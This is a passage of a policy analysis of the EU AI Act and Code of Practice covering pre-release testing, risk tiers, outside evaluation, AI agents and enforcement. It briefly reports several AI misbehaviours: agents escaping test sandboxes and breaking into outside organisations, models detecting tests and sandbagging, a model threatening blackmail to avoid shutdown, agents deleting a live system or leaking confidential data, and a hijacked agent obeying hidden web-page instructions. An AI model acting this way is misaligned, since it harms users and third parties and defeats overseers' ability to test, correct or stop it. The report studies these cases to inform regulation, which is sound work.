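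Even if the Commission is right about the duties, some of its remedies are of little use before release. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an unreleased model cannot be withdrawn from customers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs, but he described the strongest ones as applying to dangerous models "placed on the EU market". Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggested restricting models' internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problems.

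### Release to selected customers

Between internal use and public release, a company can offer a model to a small group of customers. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme gave selected technology and cybersecurity companies access to the model so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools.

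A small release can place a model on the EU market, because the definition sets no minimum number of customers. Whether it does depends on where customers can use the model. Orrick points out that every example of market placement in the Commission's guidelines refers to the EU or European market. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to different arrangements.

| Who uses the model | Is it on the EU market? |
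|---|---|
| A few customers, including one that uses it in the EU | Yes |
| A few customers, all of whom use it outside the EU | Probably not |
| A foreign company that builds it into a product for the EU | Yes, and the model's developer has the duties unless it has clearly excluded the EU market |
| Only the developer's staff, to run a service for EU customers | Yes, in the Commission's view |

In *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Kuśmierz (2026) sees the limited release of Mythos as an example of how to comply with the Act. Guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends staged access and vetted users, and Anthropic appeared to be following it. But if a company limits a release to customers outside the EU, it may avoid the Act altogether. European organisations could not then use the model for defence, while an attacker who obtained it could still target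 them from abroad.

A limited release can also leave European authorities poorly informed. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without obtaining access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, so access depended on what each company was willing to offer.

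### What would settle the question

The Commission could use a formal decision to take a position on whether the duties apply before release. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. Opening proceedings would not answer the question, but in a final decision against either company, the Commission would have to identify the duty the company had broken and explain why that duty applied during testing. If the Commission closed the case because the companies had improved their safeguards, the question could remain open.

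The company could challenge a decision against it in the EU courts. The courts could accept that the duties cover a model's whole life but still reject the official's idea that an escape brings a model under the Act. A ruling could take years, and in the meantime companies would keep testing new models without knowing exactly which rules applied.

The Commission could give companies an answer sooner by revising its guidelines to state when the duties begin and whether training a future product counts as an essential internal process. But the guidelines are not binding and cannot extend the Act beyond what its articles allow.

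Only legislators can change the Act's exclusion for testing before release. The Omnibus amended several paragraphs of Article 2 in 2026 but left this exclusion as it was. A further amendment could state that the duties for models with systemic risk apply during testing and internal use, whether or not the provider ever sells the model. This would make some research slower and more expensive, but legislators could limit the change to models above the computing threshold, which would leave the exclusion in place for most universities and small companies.

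## What providers must do, and whether it is enough

Once a model with systemic risk comes under the Act, Article 55 gives its provider four duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
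- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that come from developing, selling or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyber attack.

The article sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and no minimum number of tests. Harmonised standards should eventually supply these details, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that European standards often take up to three years to write, and longer for subjects as technical as this one. Until then, most of the detail is in the Code of Practice.

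Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code in three rounds of consultation with more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

### Who has signed

By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

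Meta has refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Mondaq). A year later Meta had still not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It did accept the separate code on marking AI-generated content, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026).

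Meta must comply with Article 55 even though it refused to sign the Code. A provider that has not signed must show by other means that it complies, and must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code's, and warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. This also applies to xAI on transparency and copyright, because it did not sign those parts of the Code. The Code is therefore a standard of comparison even for companies that reject it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) has already compared Meta's and xAI's own safety frameworks with the Code's rule on acceptable risk.

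Under the recitals to the Omnibus, signing the Code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", although CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that it does. The practical benefit is that the Commission concentrates on whether the company keeps the promises in the Code. Until August 2026 the Commission also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

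Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### From the framework to the incident report

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory of the safety chapter must assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.* The model could make such weapons easier to obtain or more destructive, or contribute to an accident.
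- *Loss of control.* People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence.* The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on power grids.
- *Harmful manipulation.* The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at biology and wants to sell it in the EU. If the company has signed the chapter, it has to go through eight steps.

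1. *Write a framework.* The company explains in advance how it manages systemic risk. For biological weapons, it defines levels of danger, called risk tiers, and describes the safeguards it would need at each. It also estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher tier than any of its existing ones. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The company chooses the tiers.
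2. *Identify the risks.* Biological weapons are on the compulsory list, so the company cannot leave them out. It writes scenarios, such as a biology graduate who uses the model to grow a dangerous virus in a rented laboratory. How many scenarios to write, and in how much detail, is up to the company. If none of them involves a well-equipped terrorist group, its tests may not either.
3. *Analyse the risk.* The company reads the scientific literature, consults experts and tests the model, for instance with virology questions or an uplift study. Its testers must be able to get as much out of the model as a real attacker could. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It chooses the methods, and the estimate may be a figure or a word such as "moderate".
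4. *Decide whether the risk is acceptable.* The company compares its findings with its tiers and leaves a safety margin for error. The tiers must be measurable, must refer to what the model can do, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company decides how wide the margin should be and whether the risk is acceptable.
5. *Reduce the risk.* If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not proceed until it is. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain questions, filter the answers, or sell only to laboratories it has vetted. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to get round them. The company picks the safeguards and then repeats the assessment.
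6. *Secure the model.* A thief who copied the model could strip out its refusals. The company must protect it against insiders and against a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The company judges whether to expect stronger attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service. It is exempt from this step if anyone can already download a more capable model, presumably because a thief would gain little.
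7. *Report to the AI Office.* The company explains in a Model Report why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It includes its test results and at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. The AI Office must have the report by the day of release. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later, provided the company has sent an interim one. The company does not have to wait for approval.
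8. *Monitor the model and report incidents.* After release, the company watches how people use the model and reports serious incidents. For its most capable models, it normally also updates the Model Report every six months.

The deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
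| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber attack or the theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines also apply when the company only has good reason to suspect that its model played a part. It then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

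The five-day category is relevant to the break-ins of summer 2026. It is unclear whether a break-in counts as a serious incident under the Act's list of harms. The Code explicitly mentions cyber attacks, so a signatory would struggle to argue that it need not report a serious one. However, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict.

Incident reports do little to protect against biological weapons, because the first report may arrive after many people have died. Protection depends almost entirely on what the company does before it releases a model, when the company itself makes most of the important choices.

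### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The Code does not specify what level of biological risk is unacceptable. Two companies could have equally capable models, each able to help a novice grow a known virus. One might place this ability in its highest risk tier and withhold the model, while the other might reserve that tier for models that can design new viruses, and release its model with a filter. They could both comply with the Code, as long as each had justified its tiers.

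CSET acknowledges that companies set their own risk limits, but sees an advantage in making them do so in advance, because a company that has written down its limit cannot quietly relax it as a launch approaches. CSET reported that almost none of the leading companies had previously defined acceptable risk.

This protection is weaker than it sounds because the Code allows a company to update its framework at any time and does not forbid it to raise a limit. A company could therefore raise a limit shortly before a launch, as long as it records the change, gives its reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

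The public may not see the limits a company sets, because the company has to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticises this because outsiders cannot examine limits that are not published.

The AI Office can object to a company's tiers. Samwald and colleagues require tiers to be "appropriate" and state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of following the law. But the AI Office would have to argue each case without an official figure to cite. While the Code was still in draft, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at Oxford University, argued that defining an "unacceptable" level forces people to decide how much risk they will take. The final Code requires that decision but leaves it to the company that profits from the release.

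### An attempt to put a number on it

The problem goes beyond the Code. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or provides a way to check it. These frameworks include the AI Act, the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

Their claim needs qualifying for the Code, which does require tiers to be measurable. But a company can meet that requirement by measuring ability, for example with a virology test, and the score does not measure how likely an attack is.

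Levy and Perl model their proposal on aviation, where the probability that a critical function such as flight control fails must be no more than one in a billion per hour. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system has to work. The developer would then use statistics to show that the system stays below that limit.

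Their example is a car's automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The second stage would work as follows.

1. The tester draws a random sample of images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian.
2. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of each image, for instance with glare or a scratched lens.
3. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer.
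4. If these confidence values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the tester can calculate how often an altered image would lead to a mistake. If they do not, a mathematical transformation may correct this.
5. The tester averages the results over all the images and adds a margin of error. The system passes if the total is below the limit.

The method doesn't require access to the model's internals. On networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates were within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours.

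The difficulty is the size of the sample. Levy and Perl calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. For scores between 0 and 1, the number of images needed is

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where t is the margin of error and α is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside it. With α at 1%, a margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 images. A margin of 10⁻⁹ takes 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion images a second would need more than 70 years. Simply counting failures would be quicker, but the tester would still need 4.6 billion trials in a row without a single one.

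The method is also less reliable for language models. When the researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the confidence values often did not follow a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still close, for example 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, but this error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than the aviation limit. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and say that full validation would require tests on a deployed system.

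The method faces a more basic obstacle with biological misuse because it measures accidental failures, not malicious attacks. Glare makes a camera fail by accident, whereas an attacker will keep rewording a question until the model answers. Testers also cannot draw a random sample of future terrorists.

The first stage of the proposal is more useful here than the second. A public authority could set limits on things that testers can measure, such as how often skilled attackers get past a model's safeguards, or how much better novices do at a harmless laboratory task with the model's help. These limits would apply to every company, though they would not give the probability of an epidemic.

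### The case for flexible duties

Supporters of the Code reply that any fixed number would be arbitrary or soon out of date. The Act's computing threshold already has this problem. A limit based on today's virology tests could become just as outdated, because a test is useless once every new model gets full marks.

The Code instead requires "state of the art" methods, which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already consider best practice. When researchers invent a better test, signatories are supposed to adopt it without waiting for a new law. The Code also allows a company to use a different method if it can show the result is at least as safe. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen made a similar case for the Act as a whole, saying it could keep pace with the technology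 and pointing to the advice of a scientific panel of 60 experts.

The Code is demanding compared with what companies did before. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that it turns the Act's general requirements into concrete standards. CSET judged that it went far beyond industry practice at the time, citing a study in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantial tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. CSET thought the Code was more likely to have an effect beyond Europe because training separate models for different markets is expensive, but warned that companies could limit this effect by choosing their own ways to comply with the Act.

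These are good reasons for flexible methods, but weaker reasons for letting each company choose its own limit. Levy and Perl compare acceptable risk to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will tolerate and does not guarantee anyone's safety. Governments set speed limits even though these are somewhat arbitrary too. The Code already contains fixed numbers for deadlines and for the strength of the hackers that a company must keep out. The AI Office could add common limits for the four compulsory risks and revise them when it reviews the Code, which it must do at least every two years. A badly chosen limit could block useful models or give false reassurance, so the AI Office would have to be ready to correct it.

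### How far the tests can be trusted

A limit is only useful if tests show reliably whether a model has crossed it. Recent evidence gives several reasons for doubt.

Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5–20% of cases after minor changes in format. If a model refuses a dangerous question during testing but answers one in 20 reworded versions, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt is independent.

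Bengio and colleagues reported that models are getting better at recognising tests, which can make them look safer than they are. A model may behave better in a test than in normal use, so a test for loss of control finds nothing. It may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

One way to detect this is to read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it is probably in a test, the testers know to discount the result. This works only while the written reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. If new training methods make the reasoning shorter, stranger or less faithful, testers will lose one of their best warnings, and they won't be able to tell from the test scores that they have lost it.

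To address these problems, the Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. They should also tell the AI Office if the model's reasoning becomes harder for people to follow. But a company can comply fully and still be deceived, because no known technique reliably rules deception out. The safety margin is supposed to cover such errors, but the company must set it without knowing how large the errors are.

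Tests can also be dangerous. In the break-ins of summer 2026, the agents harmed outside organisations while being evaluated. The Code's security measures include sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that keep a model away from other systems. The incidents showed that such barriers can fail, and more realistic tests of cyber abilities usually give the model more opportunities to get out.

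### When outsiders must test the model

Independent testers can correct for a company's interest in a good result. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would effectively reduce systemic risk. In the same survey, 98% thought such audits were technically feasible.

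The Code requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the company's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. The company must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. For most tests, at least 20 business days is appropriate under the Code. Independent evaluation is not required in two cases.

The first exception applies when a company has looked early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The company may then rely on its own tests, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter for biological weapons, where few people have both the scientific knowledge and experience of testing AI.

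The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the old one on relevant tests, and the company must see no new way for it to cause harm. This avoids pointless repetition when a company releases a smaller or cheaper version.

An older model can qualify as a safe reference for a new one if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company could therefore skip outside evaluation of the new model by comparing it with one that no outsider had ever tested. The Code also lets companies disregard minor increases in ability, and does not clearly prevent these from adding up over several models.

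After release, companies must normally give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. These rights are valuable to researchers, but the company sets the criteria for admitting evaluators, and any dangerous flaw they discover at this stage is already in a product people can use.

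### The weaker place of fundamental rights

The Code treats fundamental rights less strictly than its four compulsory risks. Signatories must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent, but none of these is on the compulsory list. Of the four compulsory risks, harmful manipulation comes closest, because its definition mentions exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics.

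A company therefore has to assess the risk of biological weapons in full, but can first consider whether discrimination by its model is a *systemic* risk. If older models are just as biased, it can argue that the risk is not systemic, and it then needs no tiers, safeguards or outside evaluators for discrimination under this chapter. Even if it classifies discrimination as systemic, it may use other criteria where measurable tiers are unsuitable, which the Code does not allow for the four compulsory risks.

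Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act handles this better. It lists harm to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that very large platforms must assess, so a platform cannot define systemic risk in a way that excludes such harm.

The narrow list is defensible partly because data protection and equality law already protect these rights. The developer of a general-purpose model also often cannot know whether a customer will use it to choose employees or write poems, so the provider of the finished recruitment tool is in a better position to test for discrimination in hiring.

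But that provider usually cannot retrain the underlying model. It can adjust its own product or change suppliers, but the high-risk rules will not require it to do either until December 2027. The developer can correct the bias at its source, and a test for common forms of discrimination would cost it little compared with a laboratory uplift study. The AI Office could propose adding such a test at its next review of the Code without any change to the Act, but each company could choose whether to sign the new version.

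## AI agents

Dividing duties between a model's developer and the provider of the finished product gets harder when the product can act on its own. A chatbot's user decides what to do with its answer, but an AI agent may send an email, pay an invoice or change a database itself. Legislators drafted the Act before capable agents were widely used, so agents are the main test of whether it can cover systems they did not have in mind.

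### How the Act classifies an agent

The Act has no legal category for agents. It defines an AI system as one that works with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and produces outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent meets every part of this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

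An agent is usually subject to two sets of rules, because it combines a general-purpose model with the software around it, such as instructions, memory and connections to other programs. Different companies often make the two parts. AAIF, an industry body, warns that a model provider's compliance work does not cover an agent that another company builds on the model.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, as with other AI systems. In Nannini and colleagues' examples, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. One that answers customers' questions and issues refunds is normally subject only to the Act's transparency duties, unless a company uses it for decisions about credit or insurance. If the underlying model poses systemic risk, the model's provider also has the duties in Article 55. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when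 deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk.

Agents for general office work are the hardest to classify, because the Commission's draft guidelines may treat a product marketed for almost any task as high-risk. The Commission promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. If the final version keeps this interpretation, many office agents will be subject to the full high-risk rules from December 2027. Otherwise, few of the Act's requirements will apply to most of them, regardless of how much damage they can do.

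### Why agents fit the Act badly

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act applies to agents in principle but works poorly in practice. They say the Act is based on the assumptions that a system has clear limits when someone deploys it, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role.

These assumptions suit software that scores loan applications. It has one narrow task, works much the same way from month to month, and the roles of the bank and the software company are fairly clear. What an agent can do, by contrast, depends on what people connect it to. An office that gives its agent access to the payroll creates new risks without changing the agent's code. The agent's behaviour may also shift as it stores memories and reacts to earlier results. When something goes wrong, the model, the agent's software, an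 outside tool and the customer's settings may all have contributed, and no single company can see the whole cause. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem".

Nannini and colleagues take the stricter view that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, a provider could not lawfully sell such an agent for high-risk uses, so the Act is not too weak in this case.

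### Five challenges and the rules that address them

Gardhouse and colleagues test the Act against five challenges: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. They assume a high-risk agent that runs on a model with systemic risk, because the Act's requirements are most extensive in that case. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the findings on them are predictions about how they will work.

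Agents can perform well at one task and badly at a closely related one. Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. An improved version did better at Anthropic, but it lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

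Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Testers can measure accuracy only against a right answer, which may not exist for an agent that allocates scarce housing aid and must balance speed, fairness and local priorities. Consistency has the same weakness, since testers usually measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness. Robustness suits agents better, but the Act treats it mainly as resistance to technical faults, which it addresses with backups and fail-safes. Backups don't help when an agent has no technical fault but pursues its goal by the wrong means. In another Anthropic experiment, for example, Claude learned from a simulated company's emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

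Article 9 adds continuous risk management, but only for risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Code of Practice does more for performance than either article, because it requires open-ended tests of how a model behaves when using tools over a long task.

Criminals can misuse agents by running their own or hijacking someone else's. In one case, attackers hid instructions in a web page, and Google's Antigravity agent followed them and stole a user's login details and code. Most of the Act's protection against misuse is in Article 55 and the Code. The usual safeguards, such as filters and refusals, work best against a single harmful request and may miss a plan split into many innocent-looking steps.

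Article 15(5) requires the finished system to resist outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities, and lists attacks such as poisoned training data. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the list doesn't fit hijacked agents well. This criticism is only partly convincing. The general duty covers more than the listed attacks, and one of those attacks, inputs designed to make a model err, arguably includes hidden instructions. Their criticism of the rules for deployers is stronger, because deployers need to do little against hijacking except follow the provider's instructions.

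The AI Act's main privacy provision is Article 10, which governs the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. But an agent collects much of its data later, while it works. An assistant that books a medical appointment may need to share the patient's medical history but should not reveal the patient's debts, and Article 10 does little to regulate such disclosures. In 2025 a start-up's agent revealed confidential details of a possible takeover to an outsider, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. Article 26(9) requires deployers to use the provider's information when they assess privacy risks under the GDPR, but deployers cannot list in advance everything an agent will find. The GDPR still limits what deployers may do with personal data, so people have some protection despite this weakness in the AI Act.

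Equity covers both who benefits from agents and whether agents treat people fairly. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act addresses access to the benefits mostly through non-binding provisions. On fairness, Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A private employer whose agent handles recruitment is exempt from this requirement.

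Gardhouse and colleagues also object that an occasional assessment may miss changes in an agent's behaviour. Deployers must update the assessment if relevant elements change during use, as Uuk notes in describing the template that the Commission put out for comment in November 2026. How much this helps depends on whether a gradual change in behaviour counts as a relevant change.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning that people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop them. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for many agents. An agent can act faster than anyone can read, and an automatic shutdown works only if its designers foresaw the event that should trigger it. Some actions are also impossible to undo.

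They also find the duties lopsided. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but Article 26 does not clearly require the deployer to carry them out. It requires the deployer to follow the instructions, appoint competent people and monitor the system. An authority could argue that a deployer who ignores an oversight measure in the instructions is not following the instructions, but this argument is untested.

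### An agent that deletes a customer's file

Suppose that in 2028 an accountancy firm asks its office agent to remove duplicate customer records. Two customers have similar names, and the agent permanently deletes one customer's entire file. The agent's provider built it on another company's model, which poses systemic risk, and connected it to a third company's database tool. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports a much larger accident of this kind, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage.

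| Company | Duties under the AI Act | What it could know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Assess systemic risks, including those from foreseeable use in agents; explain the model's abilities and limits to the agent's provider | How the model behaves with tools in tests, but not that this agent can delete customer files |
| Agent's provider | If the agent is high-risk: manage risks, make it robust, design it for human oversight and write instructions | Which tools and permissions the agent has, but little about why the model makes mistakes |
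| Tool maker | No role of its own; a written agreement with the agent's provider if the agent is high-risk | That a deletion command may arrive with valid permission, but not whether it is a mistake |
| Accountancy firm, as deployer | If the agent is high-risk: follow the instructions, appoint a competent overseer, monitor the agent and keep its logs | Which files matter and what access it has granted, but little about how the agent decides |

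The model provider's strictest duties would not help, because they cover systemic risks and the loss of one file is far too small to be one. The provider must still give the agent's maker a "good understanding" of the model's limits. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the provider could try to meet this duty with a few general warnings, and that the agent's maker has little power to demand more.

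Tidying customer records is not a high-risk use. If the agent's provider had consistently excluded high-risk uses, the duties marked "if the agent is high-risk" would not apply. According to Mondaq, even the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has an exception for internal assistants used by trained staff. Quite possibly nobody would have broken the AI Act, but the accountancy firm would still be accountable for the loss under the GDPR, which treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach.

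The result changes if the provider advertised the agent for every kind of work and it therefore counts as high-risk. Article 14 would then require a design that lets the firm's overseer do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- *Understand the agent's limits and notice anomalies.* The provider would have to warn that the agent can confuse similar names, and could show a list of planned deletions.
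- *Interpret its output.* The list could show why the agent regards two records as duplicates.
- *Override or reverse its decisions.* The overseer could reject a deletion, or restore the file from an archive.
- *Stop it safely.* A stop button would prevent further deletions. It would not bring back a lost file, so the provider would also need a backup.

None of these measures requires anyone to understand the model's inner workings, and a provider can make deletions reversible, so Article 14 is more workable for deletions than Gardhouse and colleagues' general criticism suggests. Nannini and colleagues also stress limits on an agent's permissions that are enforced outside the model. If the database rejects deletion commands from the agent, the agent cannot delete the file, whatever the model outputs.

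Payments and emails are harder to control. The provider can require approval before each one, but an employee who has to approve hundreds a day may stop reading them. Gardhouse and colleagues add that constant supervision is expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

### What guidance can and cannot fix

Nannini and colleagues think legislators chose not to mention agents in the Act because they wanted a technology-neutral definition that would not need revising for each new design. The Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories assessing risks such as loss of control must consider whether a model can evade human oversight, learn as it works or collude with other AI systems.

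Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that much can improve without new legislation. They want the technical standards for high-risk systems to explain how people should oversee agents, how providers should manage data that agents collect continuously, and what accuracy means when a task has no single right answer. They also ask the AI Office to tell model providers which uses of their models in agents they should foresee, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who must deal with harms that arise only when several agents interact.

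The standards may not be enough. Nannini and colleagues say the draft standard on risk management takes account of a system's autonomy. But a report by The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati both work, predicted that the standards would probably not deal fully with agents.

Guidance can only explain duties that the Act already contains. For example, the AI Office could clarify how Article 14 applies to deletions. But it would take an amendment to give tool makers a role under the Act, extend Article 27 to private employers, or apply Article 14 to agents that are not high-risk.

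### What authorities did in 2026

The Commission has moved cautiously on agents. It had updated its public answer on them by May, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), but still describes its views as "only preliminary". It has also invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

Its advisers are also at an early stage. On 16 November the AI Office offered the Advisory Forum a choice between AI agents and AI companions as a topic, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Members discussed both in small groups as possible subjects for future advice. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that a week later the panel discussed the scope of its first work on loss of control. The panel had already contributed questions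 to the Commission's inquiry into agents that escaped from tests.

The Commission has proposed separate rules for agents that shop on a consumer's behalf. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that, under the proposal of 11 November, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, some, or none. If the agent's provider earns money from a recommendation, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation in every case. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, which would apply a year after it enters into force. It would not cover the accountancy firm's agent, which makes no contracts for consumers.

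The Dutch data protection authority warned on 12 February about serious security risks in agents such as OpenClaw, an experimental assistant. That month, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

Dutch MP Zwinkels asked the government whether Dutch and European supervision, including the AI Act, was adequate for autonomous AI. In *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026), State Secretary Aerdts replied on 29 April by listing the rules that apply, but did not say whether they were enough. Aerdts acknowledged that it may become unclear who is responsible for what an agent does, and urged great restraint with experimental agents, which should not run on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. The government also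 promised a draft framework in 2026 to help public bodies decide when to use AI, including autonomous assistants.

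## Enforcement: powers, staff and first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and punish breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. By early December it had asked many questions but had not announced any model evaluations, orders to providers or fines.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission has five main powers over these providers, listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

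1. *Request information.* According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask for the documents that providers must keep and for anything else it needs to check compliance. It must give its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false answer.
2. *Evaluate the model.* The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
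3. *Request corrective measures.* Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can tell a provider to meet basic duties such as documentation, or to reduce a systemic risk.
4. *Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.* The same article covers this.
5. *Fine the provider.* The European Commission's *Article 101* covers intentional and negligent breaches.

The law calls the third and fourth powers "requests", but a provider risks a fine if it ignores them, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model.

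The Commission does not have to use these powers in order, so it can fine a provider for neglecting systemic risk without first evaluating the model. But it can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the AI Office has too few people to evaluate models, it will also struggle to make companies improve their safeguards. Article 93 does not set this condition for withdrawing a model, though a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

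A serious evaluation requires more access than customers have. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), providers may have to give evaluators access to things including source code, the model's weights and the computers it runs on. Evaluators can get the same access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot learn their tests and prepare its next model for them. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

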